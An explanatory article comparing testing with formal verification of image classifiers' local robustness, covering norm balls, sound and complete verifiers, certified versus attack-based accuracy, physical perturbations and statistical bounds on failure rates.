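# Testing image classifiers on neighbouring inputs, compared with formal verification

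## What a passed test shows and what a proof shows

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may still misclassify a copy altered so slightly that a person sees no change. Engineers can test for this weakness around a particular photograph by running the network on altered copies and looking for wrong answers. They can also use formal verification, in which they try to prove mathematically that the network gives no wrong answer on any copy within a stated set. A test that finds no failures covers only the copies that engineers ran, while a proof covers every copy in the set.

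### Pixels, scores and margins

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes a file in which each image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides these values by 255, so that every number the network receives lies between 0 and 1.

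The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and, in most layers, applies a simple non-linear function to the result. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output class.

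The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a truck gets 4.1 for "truck", 3.6 for "automobile" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.5. If a slightly altered copy gets 3.7 for "truck" and 3.9 for "automobile", the margin is −0.2, and a negative margin means the image is misclassified.

### A statement about every neighbour

Before testing or proving anything, researchers must define the neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs around a given image on which the network must behave acceptably. They mostly use a norm ball, which contains every input within a chosen distance of the image. In the usual version, no pixel value may differ from the original by more than a radius, epsilon (ε). For 8-bit images, researchers write ε as a fraction of 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each stored value move up or down by at most eight steps.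 The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. With only two pixel values, the usual ball is a square, while straight-line distance gives a disc.

Local robustness is the property that the margin stays positive on the whole neighbourhood of one image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write it as a "for all" statement. With x for the original image and x′ for a neighbour, it reads:

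for all x′ in the ball of radius ε around x: margin(x′) > 0

A single input in the neighbourhood that fails the property is enough to refute it. Such an input is called a counterexample, and also an adversarial example when someone has searched for it. The original image belongs to its own neighbourhood, so a network that gets it wrong fails the property. Confirming the property is much harder, because passing tests on some neighbours doesn't show that the untested ones would pass.

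*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), states the same property as a minimisation problem, in which the task is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and check whether it is above zero. Testers and verifiers both estimate this minimum. A tester computes the margin at some points, and the lowest value it finds may be above the true minimum but never below it. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a neighbourhood, typically computes a lower bound on the margin, which may be less than the true minimum.

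### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). (Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the same two units, on the same square of inputs, at the front of a slightly larger worked example.) The correct class has a constant score c, and the only other class has the sum of the two units as its score. So

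margin = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The point (0, 0) represents the original image. Its neighbourhood is the whole square, a norm ball with ε = 1.

Where x1 is at least as large as the absolute value of x2, both units output their inputs unchanged, and the two outputs add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. Everywhere else, at most one unit's output is above zero, and it stays below 2. The largest possible total is therefore 2, reached all along the edge x1 = 1, so the smallest margin is c − 2. The network is robust on this neighbourhood when c = 2.5, which gives a smallest margin of 0.5, but not when c = 1.99, which gives −0.01.

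A tester or a verifier starts without this knowledge and has to discover it. Suppose a tester tries the following points in order.

| Point (x1, x2) | Margin with c = 2.5 | Margin with c = 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.50 | 1.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| (−1, 1) | 2.50 | 1.99 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Both networks pass at all four points, although one of them is faulty. Both would also pass at thousands more points with x1 at or below 0.9. Testing the point (1, 0) exposes the fault in the network with c = 1.99. The network with c = 2.5 passes there too, but five passes don't prove that it has no fault.

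Whether the network is robust also depends on the radius. On a smaller ball of radius ε around (0, 0), the two units add up to at most 2ε, so the network with c = 1.99 is robust for every ε below 0.995. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the neighbourhood.

### At least n failures, or at most n

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as trying a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. They treat the choice of inputs as a separate matter, since one can test or verify on naturally occurring images only, or also on unusual ones that an attacker might construct.

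Goodfellow and Papernot's central argument was that incomplete testing gives only a lower bound on the number of failing inputs. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist. Someone responsible for security needs to know that at most n exist, because an attacker can send inputs that the tester never tried. An attack is a search for counterexamples, usually one that follows the network's gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot gave the example of a network that withstands a quick attack but fails against a slower, more thorough one. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

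The two bounds would meet if the tester ran every neighbour. Some neighbourhoods are small enough for this, but a norm ball around a photograph is too large. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels at ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values can take up to 17 settings: the original, eight steps up and eight steps down (fewer if the value is close to 0 or 255). The image therefore has up to 17^3072 neighbours, or about 10^3780, and a machine that classified a billion images a second would need some 10^3763 years to run them all. Reducing ε to a single step, 1/255, still leaves up to 3^3072 images, about 10^1466. A proof about a norm ball this large therefore has to deal with whole regions of inputs at a time.

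In 2017 few tools could formally verify an image classifier. The earliest verifier that Goodfellow and Papernot described could handle only one hidden layer with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Another could handle networks of realistic size, but only by assuming that some units did not matter for a given image, so it could miss a counterexample that broke this assumption. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that "so far we only know how to test". They also thought testing was still good enough, because networks then failed so easily that a simple test exposed the flaw.

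That conclusion no longer holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which verifiers attempt thousands of instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits, an image with its epsilon, and a set number of seconds. In the main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Some instances don't involve images, and a contest selects problems that some tool has a chance of solving, so the count doesn't measure how well verifiers handle the largest networks in use. It does show that proving such properties has become routine for some networks.

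Faster verifiers have not removed two other limits that Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out. First, a local proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and nobody can list all the images around which a classifier should be stable, because nobody can foresee every photograph it will be given. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small norm balls because human observers agree that everything inside them belongs to the same class, but the region that should have one label is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that no one knows how to specify. The digit-classifier instance in the 2026 contest is still defined by one central image and one epsilon, so both limits apply to a proof of it and to a test on the same neighbourhood.

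Testing also has a computational advantage over verification. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) use "verification" only for techniques that give a provable guarantee. They describe testing as a technique that gives up this guarantee but needs less computation, works on large networks and supplies evidence for an assurance case, the documented argument that a system is fit for use.

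### Sound and complete verifiers

How to interpret a verifier's output depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. Running the classifier on every neighbour would be sound and complete, but would require the amount of computation calculated earlier.

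A "proven" result can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, and even a verifier that is sound on paper can be wrong in practice because of rounding errors in the running system. Completeness matters when the verifier fails to find a proof. If an incomplete verifier fails to prove an image robust, either the network has a counterexample there or the verifier's lower bound on the margin was too low. In the two-input example with c = 2.5, a crude verifier might establish only that the margin never falls below −1.5. That bound is correct, but because it is negative, it doesn't show whether the input is robust. The input is in fact robust, since the true minimum is 0.5. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, use the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify. It is therefore a mistake to read "not proven" as "not robust" when the verifier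 is incomplete, or when a complete verifier has run out of time.

Li and colleagues explain why people use incomplete verifiers. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that every known complete method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Incomplete methods are faster but leave some cases undecided. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that where a complete verifier is fast enough to run repeatedly, one can also use it to find the robust radius, halving the range of possible values each time. On the network with c = 1.99, this procedure would converge to 0.995.

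### From single images to percentages

Papers usually report results as a fraction of a test set. Ideally this would be the true robust accuracy, the fraction of test images for which the network correctly classifies both the image and every input in its neighbourhood. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. For larger ε it is usually infeasible to compute, so papers report two measurable quantities instead.

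Robust accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attacks found no counterexample. Some of those images may have counterexamples that the attacks missed, so the figure is an upper bound on the true share. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved local robustness. Some of the remaining images may be robust without a proof, so this figure is a lower bound. Hence

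certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Engineers can compare the two results to check their tools without extra work. If any image has both a proof and a valid counterexample for the same neighbourhood, either the verifier or the testing program has a bug.

The width of the bracket depends on the tools as much as on the network. Maleki and Adibi give an example with handwritten digits where attacks put the upper bound at 48%. A slow verifier on its own certified 22% of the images. When they ran a faster verifier first and passed only the images it could not certify to the slow one, the certified share rose to 36% for the same network.

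Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. In each pair, they trained a "teacher" on adversarial examples and a "student" with a method designed to make later proofs easier. They obtained the upper bound with AutoAttack, a standard attack for such evaluations, and the lower bound with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

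| Network | Epsilon | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the student at 8/255, the bracket is less than one percentage point wide, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. For the teacher at the same radius, the bracket runs from roughly zero to 42%. The lower figure rests on a small trial in which Melis and colleagues gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and obtained no proof. This is weak evidence about how many images the verifier might certify in a longer run, and it is not evidence that the teacher is fragile. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two. It has the better attack results,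 but the student has the better proof results, and these measurements do not settle which is more robust.

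## Choosing the neighbours and the answer they should get

Tests and proofs both require deciding which inputs count as neighbours of an image and what output the network must give on them. The percentages Melis and colleagues measured, for example, apply only to the radii they chose.

### Norm balls

Researchers commonly use three kinds of norm ball. With x for the original, x′ for the neighbour and i for the position of a stored value, the conditions are:

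- maximum change: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i
- Euclidean distance: √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε
- few-pixel change: at most k pixels differ, by any amount

A maximum-change ball is a fair model of faint noise across the whole picture, or of changes made by an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. A Euclidean ball allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture hardly changes. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, altering every stored value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A Euclidean ball of that radius also contains images in which one value changes from 0 to 1. Changes to only a few pixels resemble dead sensor elements or specks of dirt.

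None of the three is a good model of ordinary changes in a scene. If a camera shifts by one pixel, the values along a sharp black-and-white edge can change by the full 255/255, and a maximum-change ball with that radius contains every possible image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to using norm balls for changes of viewpoint. A ball large enough to contain the photographs taken from the new position also contains so many other images that a proof becomes hopeless.

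### Brightness, contrast, haze and blur

Alternatively, one can choose a physical change with one or two adjustable parameters and count as neighbours the images it produces over a stated range. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel value, x′ = x + b, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor, x′ = a·x. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, group these with added noise as the simple cases, because pixel values vary linearly with the size of the change. Both formulas apply the same change to every pixel, so they leave out shadows and reflections.

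The choice of neighbours can determine whether a network is judged robust. In the two-input example with c = 1.99, brightening raises both inputs by b, which reduces the margin to 1.99 − 2b, so the network fails once b exceeds 0.995. Darkening lowers both inputs and leaves both hidden units at zero, so the margin stays at 1.99 and the network is robust to any darkening within the square.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, built a tool around changes of this sort, each with a strength s between 0 and 1. Haze mixes every pixel with a haze colour C:

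x′ = (1 − s)·x + s·C

The haze formula leaves the picture unaltered at s = 0 and turns it into a single solid colour at s = 1. It assumes uniform haze, whereas real haze thickens with distance. The contrast change turns a pixel value x into (x − 0.5·s)/(1 − s), cut off at 0 and 1, which makes dark parts darker and bright parts brighter. At s = 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.1 and 0.7 becomes 0.9. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights from a bell curve that widens as s increases. This imitates poor focus or grease on the lens, though it blurs near and far objects equally.

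For each image, DeepCert uses repeated halving to find an alteration strength at which the network starts to fail. The testing version runs the network on one altered image at each strength s it tries, so it can miss a failure at a weaker strength. The proof version uses Marabou, a complete verifier, to check the whole range from 0 to s.

Paterson and colleagues tried the tool on six classifiers of German speed-limit signs. The most accurate one on clean images, at 98.8%, fell behind its sister model (98.4%) once the haze strength passed about 0.7. A smaller model that coped relatively well with haze did poorly under the contrast change. They also ran the proof version on two of the small models, using the first 30 images of one class that the models classified correctly. In all 30 cases it gave the same haze strength as testing. For some of these images they list the smallest maximum-change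 radius and the smallest haze strength that cause a misclassification:

| Image | Model 1A, radius | Model 1A, haze | Model 1B, radius | Model 1B, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.830 | 0.010 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

On images 4 and 52, model 1B withstands the larger radius and model 1A withstands more haze. The radii come in steps of about 0.004, so a difference of one step is weak evidence that one model is better. But the two kinds of neighbourhood clearly differ greatly in scale. White haze at strength 0.6 changes a black pixel by 0.6, hundreds of times the radius at which model 1A fails on image 4.

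### Rotation, shift and camera movement

For a rotation by an angle δ, a program moves the content at position (i, j), measured from the centre of the picture, to

(i·cos δ − j·sin δ, i·sin δ + j·cos δ)

The new position rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the program interpolates between neighbouring values. A shift adds a fixed amount to each coordinate. *TSS* (2020) rounds that amount to whole pixels, so shifts of up to three pixels in each direction produce only 49 images.

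Because of interpolation and rounding, image transformations such as rotation do not combine exactly, as Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Turning a pixel image by 10° and then by 5° gives slightly different values from turning it once by 15°. The computed neighbours of a photograph are therefore only approximately the photographs that a tilted camera would have taken.

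Rotation and shift in the plane of the picture also leave out perspective. When a camera turns sideways or moves closer, parts of the scene stretch by different amounts. For a flat surface such as a traffic sign, Durand and colleagues use a standard formula that links a pixel position in the first view to its position in the second:

H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹

Here K holds the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its movement, n is the direction the surface faces and d is the surface's distance from the camera. To fill in a pixel of the new image, the program uses the inverse of H to find the matching point in the original, then interpolates. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the term with n and d disappears, so the formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat. If the camera moves, the formula doesn't account for how objects standing in front of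 one another shift apart as the viewpoint changes.

Durand and colleagues took 100 images from each of three datasets and tried to prove that no camera change within a range would alter a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of images for which they succeeded.

| Camera change | Range | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
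| Pitch (nodding) | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along one of three axes | 0–1 m | 50–73 | 21–83 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues read these figures as a sign of serious weakness. However, the percentages are lower bounds, because the method encloses each pixel's value between simpler bounds, and the enclosed set includes some images that no camera position produces. On the traffic signs, 178 attempts also ran out of time. The metres and degrees also need some caution, because small benchmark images have no known camera geometry and Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length for each dataset.

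A turned camera would see something at the edge of the picture that the original photograph doesn't contain, so the program has to fill the gap. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the proven share was 34% when Durand and colleagues filled the gap with black and 42% when they mirrored or repeated the image content. No real camera adds a black strip, so part of the difficulty in the first case came from the filling.

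Ladner and colleagues' contest includes MetaRoom, a benchmark with far smaller camera movements. They describe it as a set of indoor objects with 20 labels, in images of 32 by 56 pixels computed from a dense three-dimensional scan of the room. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another, by on the order of 0.00001 m (less than the width of a human hair) or 0.00025°. If the picture spanned 56°, one pixel would cover about a degree, and the rotation would be about 1/4,000 of a pixel. A robot's camera shakes by much more than that, so a proof for this neighbourhood is almost no evidence of how the classifier would perform as a robot drives through a room. For comparison, Durand and colleagues used movements of 10 cm when they applied their flat-scene method to a runway classifier.

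MetaRoom's neighbourhood also includes more images than its description suggests. It records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the camera's movement, and the verifier must consider every combination of values between those limits. One such combination might pair the left half of the view from one position with the right half from another. A proof over this larger set still holds for the real views, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take.

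### Neighbours from a generative model

Some changes have no convenient formula, such as a road in the rain or a face with the eyes closed. Yuan and colleagues produce them with a generative model G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image. They look for a direction v that alters one feature, and define the neighbours as the images along a line segment:

x′ = G(z + s·v), for s between 0 and a chosen limit

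This works only if the feature changes gradually along the segment and the other features stay the same. With ordinary generative models, several features may change at once, or a tiny step may alter the picture drastically, so Yuan and colleagues adjust the models to prevent both problems.

One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses a related construction for handwritten digits. Its designers trained a generative model to slant a digit, connected its output to a digit classifier and had verifiers check the combined network. A proof holds for every slanted digit the generative model can produce within the range. The neighbourhood therefore omits any slants the model never learned to draw and includes any distorted pictures it draws by mistake.

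### Stating the required output without a label

The margin depends on the correct class, so someone has to label the original image. Testers can avoid this by stating the required output relative to the output on the original, a requirement they call a metamorphic relation. For a classifier the usual relation is class(x′) = class(x), which is also how Yuan and colleagues define robustness. For a network that steers a car, one might require

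|angle(x′) − angle(x)| ≤ tolerance

A relation can also require the output to change in a known way. For example, mirroring a picture of the road should reverse the steering angle. Engineers can use unlabelled recordings from a vehicle because no one has to supply the right answer.

The drawback is that the original output may be wrong. If c = −0.5 in the two-input example, the margin is negative throughout the square, including at (0, 0), so the network gives the same wrong class for every input and still satisfies the relation. With steering angles, the errors can add up. If the original output is 3° off and the tolerance is 5°, a neighbour's output can be 8° off and still pass. Where labels exist, testers can check the original output first. The classifiers in MetaRoom give correct answers at the starting positions, and DeepCert assigns a tolerated strength of zero to any image that the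 network misclassifies before it is altered.

### When a neighbour no longer belongs to its class

Both kinds of requirement depend on the neighbour showing the same thing as the original, which is no longer true if the change is strong enough. In the experiments with speed signs, one class seemed almost immune to haze because both larger models put a blank, single-colour picture into that class. Nobody could read a speed limit from such a picture, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

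The same thing can happen in a small norm ball if the original image is ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a neighbour that the network classified as a 6 and reported it as a counterexample, although a person might accept either label.

Estimating how often a counterexample is a false alarm would have required an expert to judge thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers instead. For digits, they used nine classifiers and accepted a label if at least three agreed on it. For CIFAR-10, they used thirteen and required four. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if the network's answer was among the accepted labels.

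The verifier produced 3,320 counterexamples for three digit networks, at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and 2,231 for three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. The group judged 190 of the digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) to be false alarms. Afzal and colleagues report 6.9% and 1.95%, but these figures match only the first column of results in each set.

A manual check of 695 counterexamples for one digit network tested the stand-in, a group of classifiers. The group had reported 48 false alarms, but 13 of these were real errors by the network. Of the 647 counterexamples it had counted as real errors, 44 were false alarms. These counts give 79 false alarms in total, or 11.4% of the counterexamples (the paper prints 12.86%), and the group had found only 35 of them.

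Afzal and colleagues then changed the requirement. They allowed any label that the group accepted for the original image, and had the verifier search only for neighbours that the network gave some other label. On the same network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, and the number of images proven robust rose from 294 to 307. However, classifiers trained for the same task may share a mistake, and the verifier would then accept it.

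In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) had about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and compression. An adjustment such as brightening can hide an object in a bright scene but reveal one in a dark scene, so they measured visual change with an image-quality score that closely tracks human opinion. Their scale starts at 0, for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture, and rises towards 1 as the picture degrades.

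The participants' answers gave two limits for frost. Up to a visual change of 0.84, a classifier's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original pictures, and checking this requires labels. Up to 0.91, the classifier must give the same answers as it gave for the originals, which is a metamorphic relation. These limits allow far more change than the nearly invisible changes in most norm balls. But they apply to performance over many pictures, so a classifier can meet them and still fail on a particular car that everyone recognises. They also come from one task, and the quality score suits noise, blur and changes of light or colour better than camera movements.

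### Letting the network's own units define the neighbourhood

Even a well-chosen neighbourhood of this kind surrounds one known image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the closest two images of the same digit differ in maximum change by clearly more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest. Norm balls of that radius around the training images therefore miss practically every new image.

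Geng and colleagues propose to define the set of inputs to verify by which of the network's hidden units are active. A unit is active when its value before the ReLU is positive. For each digit, they recorded which units were active on at least 99% of its training images and which were inactive on at least 99%. These two lists form an activation pattern, and the set contains every input that matches it, however far that input is from any known image.

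For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that matches the pattern as a 1. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%) and no test image of another digit. When Geng and colleagues included only the units that behaved alike on all training images, the pattern matched 1,124 of the 1,135. However, it also matched eight images of other digits, and the guarantee no longer held.

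They also combined patterns with norm balls, using images for which earlier work had found counterexamples. With the 99% patterns, they proved robustness for six of seven digit images at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a looser threshold of 90% and only one wrong class to rule out per image, they proved it for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12.

These proofs succeed partly because the pattern excludes the inputs on which the network fails. In the two-input example, the pattern in which both hidden units are inactive covers a quarter of the square, including the original (0, 0). The margin there is exactly c, so even the faulty network with c = 1.99 passes. Its failures lie near the edge x1 = 1, where at least one unit is active, so they are outside the set. An engineer can use a pattern to identify inputs for which the answer is guaranteed, but it can't replace a neighbourhood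 chosen from the conditions in which the camera will work. A network with different weights would have a different pattern, and so would have to pass on a different set of inputs.

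## Testing randomly drawn neighbours and the guarantees that follow

Once a tester has chosen a neighbourhood and a required output, the easiest test is to run the network on randomly drawn neighbours. This can't show that every neighbour passes, but it puts an upper limit on the share that can fail. The limit holds for networks of any size or design because the tester needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

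### From n passes to a bound on the failure rate

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the neighbourhood. The usual choice for a norm ball is the uniform distribution, which makes every neighbour equally likely. In a maximum-change ball, this means changing each pixel value independently by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Choose the number of draws, n, and a confidence level.
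3. Draw n neighbours independently, run the network on each and count the failures.

Any failure is a counterexample. If all n neighbours pass, the tester can still bound the failure rate q, which is the probability that a neighbour drawn from the chosen distribution fails. Each draw passes with probability 1 − q, so all n pass with probability (1 − q)^n. If q were large, a run without failures would be very unlikely. The tester finds the value of q at which the probability of such a run is exactly 5%, and can then state with 95% confidence that

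q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For 99.9% confidence, 0.001 takes the place of 0.05 and the bound is about 6.9/n.

| Draws, all passed | Bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Bound on the failure rate, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 6.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0069% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00023% |

If a thousand randomly drawn neighbours all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million passes with no failures. If one of the thousand neighbours fails, the bound rises to about 0.47%, but that failure already shows that the network isn't robust.

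At 95% confidence, at most one test in twenty produces a bound that is too low over many tests, so a tester who applies the procedure to 100 images should expect up to five wrong bounds. Using 0.05/100 in the formula makes all 100 bounds hold together with 95% confidence, but raises each bound from 3/n to 7.6/n. A tester can easily invalidate the guarantee by accident, for instance by discarding a failing draw as a fluke, or by retraining the network on its failures and then testing it on the same draws again.

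The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but the failure rate depends heavily on the distribution. In the two-input example with c = 1.99, the failures fill a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1. The strip covers 0.25% of the square, so the failure rate under a uniform distribution is 0.25%. If the tester instead draws both inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and ignores draws outside the square, the strip is almost four standard deviations from the centre. The failure rate of the same network on the same neighbourhood then falls to about three in a million.

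Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distribution should come from the application. It would describe the measurement errors and noise that will affect a deployed model's inputs, and it could differ between inputs. One of their cases is a model that predicts fog at an airport. They consider their approach suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, because it relies on random sampling, but the 3/n bound itself holds for any number of dimensions. With photographs, the harder task is to specify a realistic distribution over thousands of pixel values.

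### A low failure rate with a counterexample nearby

A tester can't work out from a bound on the failure rate how far away the nearest counterexample is, or whether there is one. With c = 1.99, 100 uniform draws from the square all pass with probability (1 − 0.0025)^100, which is 78%. The tester needs about 1,200 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the strip at least once.

Random draws are much less likely to hit a failure when each image has thousands of input values. Take a maximum-change ball of radius ε around a CIFAR-10 image, and suppose the network misclassifies nearly every image in the ball of half that radius. A uniform draw from the larger ball lands in the smaller one only if all 3,072 values change by less than half the allowed amount, which has probability 2^−3072, or about 10^−925. No feasible number of draws at radius ε would expose this fault, but one draw at radius ε/2 very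 probably would, so it is worth sampling at several radii.

A linear score shows the same effect without such an odd arrangement of failures. Suppose the margin is a constant plus the sum of all 3,072 stored values, each multiplied by the same positive weight w. A uniform change between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3. Independent changes partly cancel, so the margin of a random neighbour varies with a standard deviation of

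w · √3072 · ε/√3 = 32wε

The worst neighbour lowers all 3,072 values by the full ε, so its margin drops by 3,072wε. That is √(3 × 3072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the margin among randomly drawn neighbours.

If the original image has a margin of ten standard deviations, a random neighbour fails with a probability of around 10^−23, so no tester will ever see a failure. But a change in the worst direction removes the margin at 10/96 of the radius. At ε = 8/255 this is less than one step of 1/255, so darkening the whole picture by 1/255 is enough to cause a misclassification. In real networks the weights differ in size, which brings the ratio below 96, and the score is not linear. Random pixel changes still cancel each other, though, so an attack that looks for the worst direction can succeed quickly where millions of random draws have found nothing.

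The failure rate under random noise matters for accidental changes such as sensor noise, which aren't chosen to cause errors. Scher and Trügler show that the distance to the nearest counterexample is a poor guide to how often such changes alter a prediction. That distance matters when an attacker may have altered the image, because an attacker can look for changes that random noise would rarely produce.

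### Estimating very rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate failure rates that are too small for plain sampling. They adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N neighbours and compute the margin of each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and record the highest margin among them as the current level.
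3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the neighbourhood or takes the margin above the level.
4. Repeat with the new set until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

On the two-input example with c = 1.99, this takes three rounds. A tenth of the square has a margin below 0.36, a tenth of that region has a margin below 0.03, and a quarter of that smaller region fails. Multiplying the three fractions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, gives the correct failure rate of 0.25%, and no round has to sample an event rarer than one in ten.

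Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them had counterexamples. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per property, found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting found one for all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. They also ran it on an image classifier with about two million weights, where an estimate took between five and fifteen minutes.

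A failure rate can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier's robustness while training it to resist changes of up to 0.1 in any pixel. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 also improved, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

Any counterexample that splitting finds is certain, since anyone can run the network on it. The failure rate is only an estimate under the chosen distribution (uniform in these experiments), with no stated confidence level. If the small random steps don't move the copies far enough from their starting points, the estimate will be biased. If no neighbour fails, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a threshold, e^−250 in the digit experiment, and treat the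 rate as zero. A rate treated as zero doesn't prove robustness, because counterexamples can still exist. In the linear example, a margin of 25 standard deviations puts the failure rate below that threshold, but the nearest counterexample is at about a quarter of the radius.

### Deciding whether the failure rate is below a limit

Often the exact rate is of no interest, and an engineer only needs to know whether it is below some limit. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called PROVERO for this question. The user sets a limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO then draws independent neighbours, uniformly in their robustness experiments, and offers two guarantees:

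- if the failure rate is at most θ, it answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ
- if the failure rate is above θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ

For rates in between, either answer is possible. Baluta and colleagues call this quantitative verification, because it rigorously bounds how often a property fails instead of proving that it never does.

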